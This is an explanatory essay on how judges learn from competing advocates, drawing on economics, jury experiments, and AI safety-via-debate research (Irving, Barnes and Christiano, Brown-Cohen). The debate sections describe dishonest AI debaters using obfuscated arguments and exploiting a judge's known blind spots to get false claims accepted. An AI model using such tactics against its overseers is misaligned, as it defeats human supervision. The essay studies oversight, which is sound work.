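When the debaters speak at the same time, even the best rule produces more wrong decisions than a well-designed interview with one of them. The best debate with a reply produces the fewest wrong decisions of any format in which speakers can only cite evidence, because the second speaker can respond to the evidence the first one chose.

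But the best rule for replies looks odd. In one version, a speaker who cites Bangkok loses only if the opponent can cite Manila, and a speaker who cites Cairo loses only if the opponent can cite Brussels. So neither Bangkok nor Cairo answers the other, although all the cities count equally. Lipman explains this by treating each argument as a coded claim about several cities. A speaker who cites Bangkok is also claiming Manila and at least one other city. The opponent refutes the claim by citing Manila, and any other reply in effect concedes it.

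Glazer and Rubinstein found some sign that people already argue this way. They asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University which of four cities would best counter bad news from Bangkok, and half chose Manila. When the bad news came from Amsterdam, 78% of another group of 62 chose Brussels. In a version about television schedules, about 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday's programmes were a better answer to Tuesday's than Thursday's were. If the opponent skips Manila or Wednesday, a listener may suspect that the evidence from there would have hurt the opponent's case. The samples were small and consisted of students, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments.

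A judge also has to be able to state her rule. The rule that requires a reply from the same part of the world is easy to explain and fits the students' intuitions, but it leads to seven wrong decisions, compared with four for the good interview. So a debate can be worse than careful questioning of a single expert, even when neither debater can lie. The judge never errs under the rule in the last row of the table, where the first speaker may name three cities without proving any of them and the second wins only by refuting one. This is "believe unless refuted" again, and it suggests that she should make an expert commit to a full list of his claims before his rival replies.

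### Paying people to look

The cases so far have involved parties who already know the facts. In practice someone has to find them, which takes money and effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why hiring two people to argue for opposite causes can be better than hiring one to look into both. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out this argument and extends it.

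Suppose the trustee is deciding whether to buy more bonds, sell some, or leave things as they are. There may be good evidence for buying, for selling, for both or for neither. She follows the evidence if she gets it on only one side, and leaves things alone if she gets it on both sides or neither. She can tie a researcher's bonus only to her decision, because she couldn't prove to a court how hard he had looked or what he had found. Each search costs the researcher $1,000 in effort and has a 50% chance of finding evidence.

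If an investor pays a single researcher a bonus whenever she buys or sells, he will search for evidence on one side and stop. That gives him a 50% chance of the bonus. If he searches both sides, he earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, and the chance of that is also 50%. The second search costs him another $1,000 without improving his chances, since evidence on the other side would cancel what he already has. She cannot solve this by rewarding him when she neither buys nor sells, because he could then earn the money by doing no work.

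Two advocates are easier to pay. She promises one of them $4,000 if she buys and the other $4,000 if she sells. When both search, each has a 25% chance of being the only one to find anything, so each expects $1,000, which just covers his costs. She therefore pays an average of $2,000 for both searches. A later extension, *Partisan Advocates*, similarly finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

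The scheme gets harder to run when evidence turns up at different times. If the advocate for buying finds something early, the advocate for selling can at most cancel that evidence, which won't lead to a sale. If his bonus depends on a sale, he will stop looking. Beniers and colleagues show that the decision-maker must then reward him for restoring the status quo too, which means sometimes paying for work that nobody did. Alternatively, she can have the two search in turn and set the second one's bonus after she has seen what the first one found. With these figures, a promise of $2,000 for cancelling the first advocate's evidence would be enough. But then either the decision takes longer or each advocate has less time to search. Government budgets often work roughly this way, with the spending ministries making their case first and the finance ministry then looking for cuts.

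If the rival specialist earns his fee only when the trustee buys his own firm's product, he has no reason to criticise the hedge once he knows she won't buy from him. She would therefore do better to pay him for finding a serious fault in the hedge, whatever she does next.

### When rivals leave an error alone

Two firms can compete for the trustee's business and still want her to believe the same false thing. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, Milgrom and Roberts's model requires that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. If both specialists sell hedges, she may learn from their debate which hedge is cheaper, but neither will volunteer that a fund like hers doesn't need one. The same thing happens in the workshop case if an absent insurer will pay and the water company wants its customer to be well compensated. The judge sees six wrecked machines and none of the working ones,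 and she puts the damage at 8 even though she has heard from two parties.

Milgrom and Roberts found that outside the favourable cases (which also include a judge who is trying to advance the parties' own welfare), she needs competition and a sophisticated scepticism together. Here that would mean noticing that both parties want a high figure and counting every unseen machine as working. The trustee can do something similar by asking who would gain if she did nothing, and whether anyone has argued for it. (Rivals may also share an honest mistake, in which case their incentives are beside the point.)

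The harm from unequal resources is harder to notice. Suppose good evidence exists on both sides of a question, so a fully informed judge would leave things as they are. The richer side finds its evidence 90% of the time and the poorer side 30% of the time. The judge then hears evidence only from the richer side in 63% of cases and only from the poorer side in 3%. If she takes what she hears at face value, she will usually favor the richer side.

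She can partly correct for this if she knows about the imbalance. If evidence for the richer side existed, that side would have found it nine times in ten. So if she started with a 50% chance that such evidence existed, the richer side's failure to produce any should lower it to about 9%. For the poorer side, the same failure alone should lower the chance only to about 41%. But she still doesn't have the missing evidence, and she cannot check a poor advocate's claim that he would have found something with a bigger budget. Letting the poorer side answer a list of definite claims means it doesn't have to prove a whole case of its own, though it may still have to inspect seven machines to find the one that runs.

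Sometimes neither side investigates, because a party will pay for an investigation only if it expects to gain more than the investigation costs. In the flood case, an engineer's test that might move the award by $1,000 is not worth $3,000 to either side, even if the result would be useful to every other workshop on the street. A test whose result nobody can predict may not be worth paying for at any price. If the party must disclose the result either way, the test will on average leave the judge's estimate unchanged, so neither the owner nor the company can expect to gain from it. A party that can withhold a bad result has more reason to run the test, but then the judge learns the result only when it helps that party. To learn the result in every case, she will have to order the test and pay for it herself.

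## How a limited judge can check a long argument

The workshop owner and the water company were arguing about only ten machines, so a patient judge could inspect them all herself. The adviser's case for the hedge might run to a thousand steps, and the trustee has time to check perhaps one or two. AI researchers have produced most of the theory of how a judge like the trustee could still reach the right answer, because anyone who supervises a capable AI model has the same shortage of time and skill.

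### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two copies of a strong AI model and a weaker human judge. Both copies see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then picks one winner, the copy that said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as something to test in each setting.

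"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had made up her mind after Alice's objection would have been wrong, so the debate continues until one debater can say nothing more that would change her mind. The debate never covers the beaches or Alaska's summer weather. If Alice had answered the point about Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she would have lost, because changing the subject concedes the point.

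Unlike lawyers in a trial, debaters never have to defend the wrong side, and both may even give the same answer. A debater can win by refuting just one of an opponent's points, however many others still stand. A debater who makes five points can therefore lose because of the weakest one. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find this rule unnatural and go on believing a debater who had made one moving point and one misleading one.

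### One path down the tree

A short debate can settle a very large question because of the rule that one refutation is enough. Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are below 1,024, and she says 173 when the right answer is 172. The judge can tell whether any single number is prime but has no time to test them all.

The judge asks Alice to split the total into a count for the numbers below 512 and a count for the rest. The true counts are 97 and 75. Alice's two figures have to add up to 173, so at least one must be wrong. Say she gives 97 and 76. Bob disputes the 76, and Alice has to split it between the numbers from 512 to 767 and those from 768 to 1,023. The true counts there are 38 and 37, so she must again give a false figure. Each split halves the range, and after ten splits only one number is left. By then Alice has committed to the claim that, for example, 1,001 is prime. Bob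 points out that it is 7 times 143, and the judge can check that on paper.

The judge has settled a question that rests on 1,024 claims by doing ten additions and one multiplication. If Alice had said 172 and split it honestly, Bob would have had no false half to choose, and he would have ended up disputing a true claim about a single number. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes in ranges far too large for anyone to test. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a million numbers would take 20 splits. A judge working alone who tested one number at random would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false claim.

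A judge can read even less if Alice first writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation. Bob then gives the position of a step he says is wrong. The judge reads that position, the step's two inputs, and the result Alice gave for it. With 1,024 steps, the judge reads 13 bits (yes-or-no symbols), 10 for the position and 3 for the step. With a million steps, the judge reads 23. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove this for debaters with unlimited computing power in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They also show that whenever a debate of manageable length can settle a question, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

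All this depends on Bob knowing where the error is and on the judge getting the last step right. Neither is easy to guarantee.

### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues compared debate with other kinds of supervision using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. If an adviser hands this judge a solution, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions, like a completed sudoku, are quick to check even if they are hard to find. With two debaters who both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it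 took.

One PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. To prove this, a lone adviser would have to list a winning reply to everything the other player might do, and the list would be too long for anyone to read. In a debate, Alice says the first player can win and plays that side, while Bob disagrees and plays the other. Whichever of them is right has a winning reply to each of the other's moves. The judge only needs to know the rules and count the score at the end. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems outside NP, though nobody has proved it.

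The comparison is a little unfair to the lone adviser, who may do better if the judge can question him. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge who puts random challenges to a single untrusted prover can also settle every problem in PSPACE. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that a rival is still needed when some steps call for a human opinion, such as whether a medical study has a serious flaw. Shamir's theorem fails in those cases because methods like his need a mathematically precise definition of the task, but two competing debaters can still make up for a weak judge.

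The result for debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always find the best move, and a judge who never misapplies the rules. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real AI models to reach all of PSPACE. They hoped the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's, would limit what people could learn from a debate. But a human judge may reject a true statement because it contradicts what she already believes, or she may lose track of the argument. If she had a 95% chance of following each of the ten splits, she would follow all ten only about 60% of the time.

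Chance events cause a different problem. Suppose the adviser claims to show where interest rates will typically be after a thousand days. He could pick a slightly unlucky but plausible movement for each day and arrive at a result that would almost never happen. His rival could not show that any single day's figure was wrong. Irving and colleagues had no general method for such cases.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

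In 2018 language models could not argue well enough to play the game in words, so Irving and colleagues tried it with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to guess a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing one pixel to show the judge, and they could not falsify the pixels they showed.

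| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change answer | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first column of percentages shows the judge's accuracy, and the other two show how often the honest debater won. Making the liar commit to a digit at the start accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement with four pixels and about half of it with six. Without that rule, the liar could wait to see which wrong digit fit the pixels.

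The debaters were search programs that tried out thousands of continuations before each move and could consult the judge while doing so. The experiment therefore shows what near-perfect play can achieve when nobody can fake evidence, so it resembles the dispute about the machines more than an argument in words. The researchers also played a game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal just one pixel. If the honest player pointed to the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest player would then ask why there was no green just above or below it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal test. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that later experiments with language models have had mixed results.

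### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe what happened when people played the game with physics questions. Dishonest debaters used many tricks, such as evasive answers or words with two senses, and the researchers changed the rules to deal with these. But dishonest debaters could also often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere although neither could say where, and the researchers found no rule to stop this.

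Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater can do no better than pick a step at random, which will find the flaw 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees the challenge fail. A sound argument would survive every time, so surviving the challenge has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01, in favor of the argument being sound. A judge who was 50% confident that the argument was sound should move to 50.3%. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, she would have to check 95 of the 100 steps, so the debate would save her almost no work.

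When an honest debater says there must be a mistake somewhere in an argument, the judge cannot tell whether to believe them, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, an enormous number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing something about the factors, and he would need to know more at each further split. They doubted that this example would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by the physics arguments. For every physics question they had been studying,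 they thought someone could build a dishonest argument that they could not tell from an honest one.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. She picks a relevant claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and supports her answer, then does the same with another claim. If her answer is wrong, she will soon have several false claims that she can use to defend almost anything.

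An expert can know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the error in someone else's argument for it. The trustee's second specialist may have seen twenty schemes like this hedge and be 90% sure that it costs too much, but still not know which line of a hundred-line derivation is wrong, especially if he would never have priced the hedge that way himself. Barnes and Christiano think this is very common, and that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out a supporting argument that a layperson could check step by step.

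A judge can still rely on arguments short enough to check, and on arguments that go wrong only if many of their steps are wrong. If a 100-step argument can reach a wrong conclusion only when at least 20 steps are false, checking ten steps at random will expose a wrong conclusion about 90% of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust. In complexity theory terms, they gave up hope of reaching PSPACE with realistic debaters and settled for the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins and sometimes be wrong.

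### When the judge cannot follow the correction

Even a rival who has found the error may be unable to explain it to the judge. One critic of the debate proposal imagined a student who knows quantum mechanics only from popular science and has a week to prepare for a mathematical exam on it. She can question two superintelligent machines. One has the goal of getting her the highest possible mark and the other the lowest, and she doesn't know which is which. The critic expected her to do badly, since half of what she learned would be subtly and maliciously wrong. Explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument often takes longer than making it, and the explanation may use ideas that the listener doesn't have. The critic also suspected that plausible lies outnumber truths, which would give the liar more to choose from.

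The student's task is harder than a judge's in one way, because she has to learn a whole subject well enough to use it, while a judge decides one claim at a time. If the machines gave different answers to an old exam question, she could make them narrow the disagreement to a line of algebra and check it herself. She could also test both on old exams with published answers, and would probably know by the first evening which one to ignore, unless the bad tutor held back its bad answers until the last day.

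But suppose the machines disagree about whether an approximation is good enough for a particular problem. The honest one may be relying on intuition that it cannot turn into steps the student could check, and then the critic's objection seems right. Irving and colleagues hoped that judges could get surprisingly far by following the logic of statements they don't understand. If both debaters accept that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, a judge who has never heard of any of these can still see that the free functor must be unique. They expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater might slip in a statement that only looked logical.

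### Writing the whole argument out

In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice has to write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. Bob then names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Since the whole argument is written out, Bob can work through it from the beginning. If one of 100 steps is false, he will find it after at most 100 checks, which add nothing to the judge's work.

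In the 2018 version of the method, an honest debater might have needed an impossible amount of computation to answer a lie. In this version, an honest debater does only a little more work than it takes to go through the argument once, and will beat a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

People often disagree about a step, so the researchers also designed a version for uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that its method was clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

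This version works well only if small errors in the steps do not add up to a large error in the conclusion. The researchers measure this with a number K. If every probability in the argument is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of reaching the conclusion can be off by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so the method saves much work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 10 for an argument of 100 steps.

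The theorem guarantees only that the right side wins 60% of the time, so a judge who wanted to be 98% sure would have to take the majority verdict of about 101 independent debates. The number of judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the judge would need about 20 million judgements on a single disputed step. Constants in proofs like this are usually much bigger than necessary in practice, so the theorem doesn't show how many judgements a real debate would need.

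Alice must also be able to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI model's own reasoning may be quite short while the version a person could check is far too long to produce. A programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before anyone asked about it. Both debaters must also predict very accurately what people would say about each step, which the researchers admit may be too much to assume.

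### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that doesn't require the whole argument in writing and gives the critic an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, not find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge.

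Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from the subclaim's truth value, which is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. If she says his probability was too low, she receives the truth value minus his probability. If she says it was too high, she receives his probability minus the truth value.

Suppose her argument has the familiar 100 steps with one false step that neither of them can locate. Bob says that the conclusion is false and gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She will gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is

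0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

She also gains nothing on average by saying "too high", because to gain she would need to know something about where the error is. Bob has therefore beaten an obfuscated argument by admitting how little he knows.

A dishonest Bob could try the same thing against a sound argument. If all 100 steps are true and he gives each a 99% chance of being true, Alice can gain only 0.01 by challenging one. To win clearly, she needs an argument that still holds if a single step fails. The researchers call this stability and measure it with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ can be 100.

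The paper's example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. To deny the claim, Bob has to give the favourable studies an average 25% chance of being wrong. Alice then gains about 0.25 by challenging a sound one, 25 times as much as in the fragile argument.

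The protocol protects against false claims even when the argument is unstable, because for any dishonest prover there is an estimator who wins on average without using much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and has at least one stable way of arguing for the conclusion. The judge will therefore reject a true claim if every argument for it is fragile. That seems sensible for the hedge, since an argument that depends on a hundred delicate steps is a poor reason to move a third of a pension fund.

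These guarantees also have limits. The bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with every extra subclaim in a split, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. The average reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level of the argument. With ρ at 4 and a depth of 10, it is about one four-millionth of a point, while the most she could gain in the last round is one point. So small an advantage might be hard to detect when training real models. The theorem also shows only that a good enough estimator exists, and training would still have to find it. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the correction.

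### When the judge makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (September 2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that these proofs count the human's verdict on the last step as correct by definition. Their own analysis allows for a person who sometimes carries out a check wrongly. In it, one AI model defends a claim without a rival, and the person checks one detail after another. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of time first.

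Zhang and colleagues prove that the judge can keep her chance of ever accepting a false claim below a limit she sets in advance, whatever the model says. To do this, she needs to know how likely each check is to let a false claim through and how often she makes mistakes. A true claim must pass every check, so its chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chances that the model answers adequately and that she checks correctly. Adding checks therefore protects her against false claims but also gives her more opportunities to reject a true one by mistake.

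The example of a conference organiser shows how hard it can be both to catch a faulty timetable and to pass a sound one. If her timetable has 100 requirements and she wants a 95% chance of catching a single conflict, she has to check 95 of them. If she wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of the requirements that are met, a perfect timetable will pass all 95 checks only 38% of the time. For a perfect timetable to pass 90% of the time, she could make no more than about one such mistake in 900 checks.

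Splitting a check into smaller ones can still help if each becomes much easier. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a checker can meet both aims by running five small random tests of a matrix multiplication, but not by spending the same total effort on doing the whole multiplication by hand. However, they assumed the figures for how demanding each task is. Their simulations used a second AI model in place of the person, so they don't measure how often people make mistakes. The answers the checker accepted unchanged were more accurate than the rest only for some combinations of task and models.

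A rival who knew where the conflict was would leave the judge only one entry to check, and so only one chance to get it wrong. But a dishonest debater may have some control over which entry that is. Suppose Alice has to say how many of 1,024 medical studies have a serious flaw, and the judge is right about 99% of them and wrong about the other ten or so. If Alice knows which studies the judge gets wrong, she can lie about one of them and answer truthfully about all the others. Bob will lead the judge to the false claim, and she will accept it despite her 99% accuracy, because Alice chose a case she gets wrong. Asking several judges would help only if they did not all make the same mistake. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate left open whether any debate could work with a judge who is wrong about some limited set of questions.

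## Human experts before lay judges

Measuring how often ordinary people pick the right expert requires questions with known answers. Boudreau and McCubbins took theirs from the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. They paid one expert to help the judges and the other to mislead them, so their experiment also tests the economists' idea that opposed interests bring out the truth.

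### Two advisers and a mathematics problem

Before each problem, the experimenter picked two subjects at random, showed them the correct answer, and let each recommend "a" or "b" to the others. The others, usually 11 people, had 60 seconds to decide. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave the problem blank. One adviser earned 50 cents for each correct answer the others gave and lost 50 cents for each wrong one. The other adviser's payments were reversed. The subjects knew these rules but not which adviser had which incentive. They couldn't judge the advisers by voice, because the experimenter read both recommendations aloud, or by reputation, because the advisers were anonymous and changed from one problem to the next.

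In some rounds the subjects heard only the two answers. In others, Boudreau and McCubbins added a fine of $1, $5 or $15 for lying, or a check on what the advisers said. With a 100% check, the experimenter replaced every false answer with the true one before reading it out. With a 50% check, this depended on the roll of a die. In the rounds closest to a debate, each adviser had three turns to give a reason for an answer, either from a list of good and bad reasons or in their own words, and the subjects then read the transcript. In one version, advisers paid $1 per turn.

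The table shows average earnings per problem, in cents. The weaker subjects had SAT mathematics scores below the group's median. Hard problems are those that fewer than half of the people working alone got right.

| Round | Weaker subjects | Stronger subjects | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed advisers | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| With a $1 fine | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
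| With a $5 fine | 34 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| With a $15 fine | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| With a 50% check | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| With a 100% check | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| With free reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| With reasons at $1 each | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

These are estimates from a statistical model, which is why one of them exceeds the 50-cent maximum. If nobody left a problem blank, someone who earns 7 cents on average is right 57% of the time, and someone who earns 35 cents is right 85% of the time.

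Hearing two opposed advisers did not help the weaker subjects, who earned 7 cents, compared with 9 cents for similar people working alone. The stronger subjects earned 19 cents, 12 cents more than the weaker ones (95% confidence interval 4 to 22 cents), probably because they could work out enough of a problem to see which adviser was lying. These results are roughly what one would expect if the advisers can only make assertions that nobody can check. The advisers did help when they agreed. Subjects then tended to assume that both were telling the truth, and they were mostly right.

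Fines brought the weaker subjects almost level with the stronger ones. The $15 fine made lying pointless, since an adviser who fooled all 11 people would gain $5.50 and pay $15, while telling the truth could never cost more than $5.50. The $1 fine still left a successful lie profitable, so Boudreau and McCubbins expected a gap to remain. But the weaker subjects earned 28 cents under it, only 4 cents less than the stronger ones.

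The fines provide little evidence in favour of debate, however, because the experimenter knew every answer and could punish every lie. Once both advisers have good reason to tell the truth, the subjects could manage with only one of them. The trustee has nobody to check her adviser's claims about interest rates when he makes them, although a contract could make him pay if they later proved false.

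When the advisers exchanged reasons for free, the weaker subjects earned 27 cents and the stronger ones 34. Boudreau and McCubbins call this 7-cent gap closed because it was no longer statistically significant, but it was the same size as the gap between people working alone. When each reason cost the adviser $1, the gap was 11 cents. The confidence intervals extend as far as 22 and 24 cents, so the true gaps could be large. The exchange of reasons seems to have helped both groups by similar amounts. With the fines, the gap shrank to 4 cents or less.

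Reasons also helped only on easy problems, where they raised earnings from 25 to 45 cents. On hard problems, subjects earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents without them. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons for hard problems were too difficult to follow, or that the advisers ended up accusing each other of lying. But the advisers may also have been part of the problem. They were ordinary subjects who had seen the answer, and they might not have understood it any better than their audience did. A real specialist could presumably have explained more.

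The fines and checks narrowed the gap between easy and hard problems in some rounds but not in others. With a 50% check, subjects lost an average of 9 cents on each hard problem. When Boudreau and McCubbins added a $1 fine for anyone the check caught lying, subjects gained 43 cents, but with a $2 fine they gained only 14. It is hard to see why the larger fine would help less, so no single figure in the table should be given much weight.

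### Finding the error or doubting everyone

A rival in court usually attacks the method behind an expert's conclusion, and jurors can react in very different ways. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* uses a classification from Cutler and colleagues, who studied expert testimony about eyewitness memory. Such testimony may have no effect on jurors. It may instead make them sceptical, so that they disbelieve all eyewitnesses, or sensitive, so that they can tell good conditions for seeing a crime from bad ones. Jurors may also ignore the substance and follow a surface cue, such as how confident the expert sounds or how much he earns.

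Suppose that 70% of jurors believe an expert whether his study is sound or flawed, and a rival then criticises it. If belief in the flawed study drops to 30% while belief in the sound one stays at 70%, the jurors have found the error. If belief drops to 50% in both cases, they have only become more sceptical, and their opinion still doesn't indicate which study is sound. If most of them believe whichever expert seems more confident, they may side with the sound study in one trial and the flawed one in the next. An experiment needs both a sound and a flawed version of the same testimony to tell these reactions apart, because with only the flawed version, a general loss of trust would look the same as finding the error.

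Expert testimony about eyewitnesses has more often made jurors sceptical than sensitive. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* summarises a review by Leippe and Eisenstadt, who found 12 studies from before 1995. In 10 of them, the expert made jurors more sceptical. Eight of the studies could also show whether jurors became more sensitive, and only two found that they did. Research on confessions has produced similar results. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors’ Perceptions* cites an experiment in which testimony about false confessions made jurors less likely to convict, whether or not the police had tricked the suspect with false evidence.

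These experts cast doubt on witnesses and confessions, but not on another expert. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested what happens when a second expert attacks the first. Members of the public, acting as mock jurors, read a transcript of a child abuse trial. Scobie (2018) describes the design in *Considering Forensic Science*. A defence expert cited research showing that leading questions make children's testimony inaccurate. Some jurors read about a sound study, and others read about one with a faulty design, such as one without a proper control group. The prosecution then called no expert, one who did not discuss the study's method, or one who explained why control groups matter. When the study was sound, the expert who discussed its method acknowledged that it was.

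The prosecution's expert made jurors trust the defence expert less and so convict more often. This happened whatever the quality of the study and whatever the prosecution's expert said about it, even when that expert admitted the study was sound.

Levett and Kovera looked for the reason in a second experiment (2009), using a civil trial about sexual harassment at work. The plaintiff's expert described a study of how men behave after watching sexualised advertisements, and the faulty version had no comparison group. Jurors gave the research its lowest ratings when it was faulty and the opposing expert explained the fault, so they had learned something about its quality. But this did not affect their verdicts. When there was an opposing expert, they found for the plaintiff less often and thought the research had less support among scientists, even when it was sound. They seem to have taken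 the opposing expert's presence as a sign that the field was divided.

That would be a poor inference in an American trial, where each side can pay for its own expert. It would be just as poor for the trustee, who hired someone to attack the hedge. She should expect him to disagree with her adviser, so she learns almost nothing from the disagreement itself. She can learn only from what he says and how well the adviser answers it.

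Kovera has described this research as an attempt to test the assumptions behind the 1993 US Supreme Court ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The court told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials, and argued that cross-examination and opposing evidence would limit the harm from any that got through. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, concluded from three studies that opposing experts were an ineffective safeguard in their current form. She also tested changes to the way experts testify, but thought these changes needed more research.

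Scobie doubts that these experiments settle the matter. People may respond unusually to a trial about child abuse. The 2008 study had no version without the defence expert, so it cannot show whether he had influenced the jurors before his rival spoke. In both experiments, the jurors had to understand the design of a single piece of research, and they decided without discussing the case.

She also argues that scepticism is sometimes the right response. Some methods of forensic identification, such as comparing facial measurements, have field-wide problems, so jurors should distrust all such evidence until someone has properly tested the method. She describes an experiment by Eastwood and Caldwell (2015) in which a prosecution expert overstated how well the defendant's hair matched hair from a crime scene. Jurors convicted less often when a defence expert explained that such comparisons are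 subjective and that hairs are not unique. The same explanation from the judge had no effect. This is one of the better results for opposing experts, but every prosecution expert in the experiment overstated the evidence, so it can't show whether the defence expert would have undermined a careful witness just as much.

Jones and Kovera (2015) had more success by giving the opposing expert a visual aid. Students acting as jurors read about an experiment on stress and eyewitness memory. In the faulty version, the researchers who showed the line-ups knew which witnesses had been under stress and could have influenced them. When the opposing expert used a flow chart to explain what makes an experiment valid, 71% of jurors correctly judged whether the study was sound, compared with 49% to 58% in the other groups. If jurors are equally accurate about sound and faulty studies, 71% accuracy gives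 a likelihood ratio of 0.71 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.4. The ratio is about 1.4 at 58% and about 1 at 49%. The chart therefore made the jurors' opinion of the study worth listening to, but their verdicts still did not depend on whether the study was sound.

Other researchers have found the same gap between judging an expert and deciding a case. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* (a 2021 experiment) found that people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference. Verdicts alone are therefore a crude measure of what jurors have understood, since a juror may spot a bad study and still reasonably think that the rest of the evidence proves guilt.

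### Cross-examination

In most trials, a lawyer rather than another expert cross-examines an expert witness. Kovera reviews the evidence on such questioning in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. A well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice when a study lacked a control group, but not when a study failed to measure what it was supposed to measure.

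Chorn and Kovera (2019) tested whether cross-examination helps jurors evaluate a psychologist's use of an intelligence test. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises the experiment, which had 192 mock jurors. For some jurors, the psychologist had used a reliable test and had no expectations about the result. For others, either the test was less reliable or the psychologist expected a particular result. In one version, she admitted under questioning that her results might be invalid, because she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes. The cross-examination still did not help jurors tell good testing from bad.

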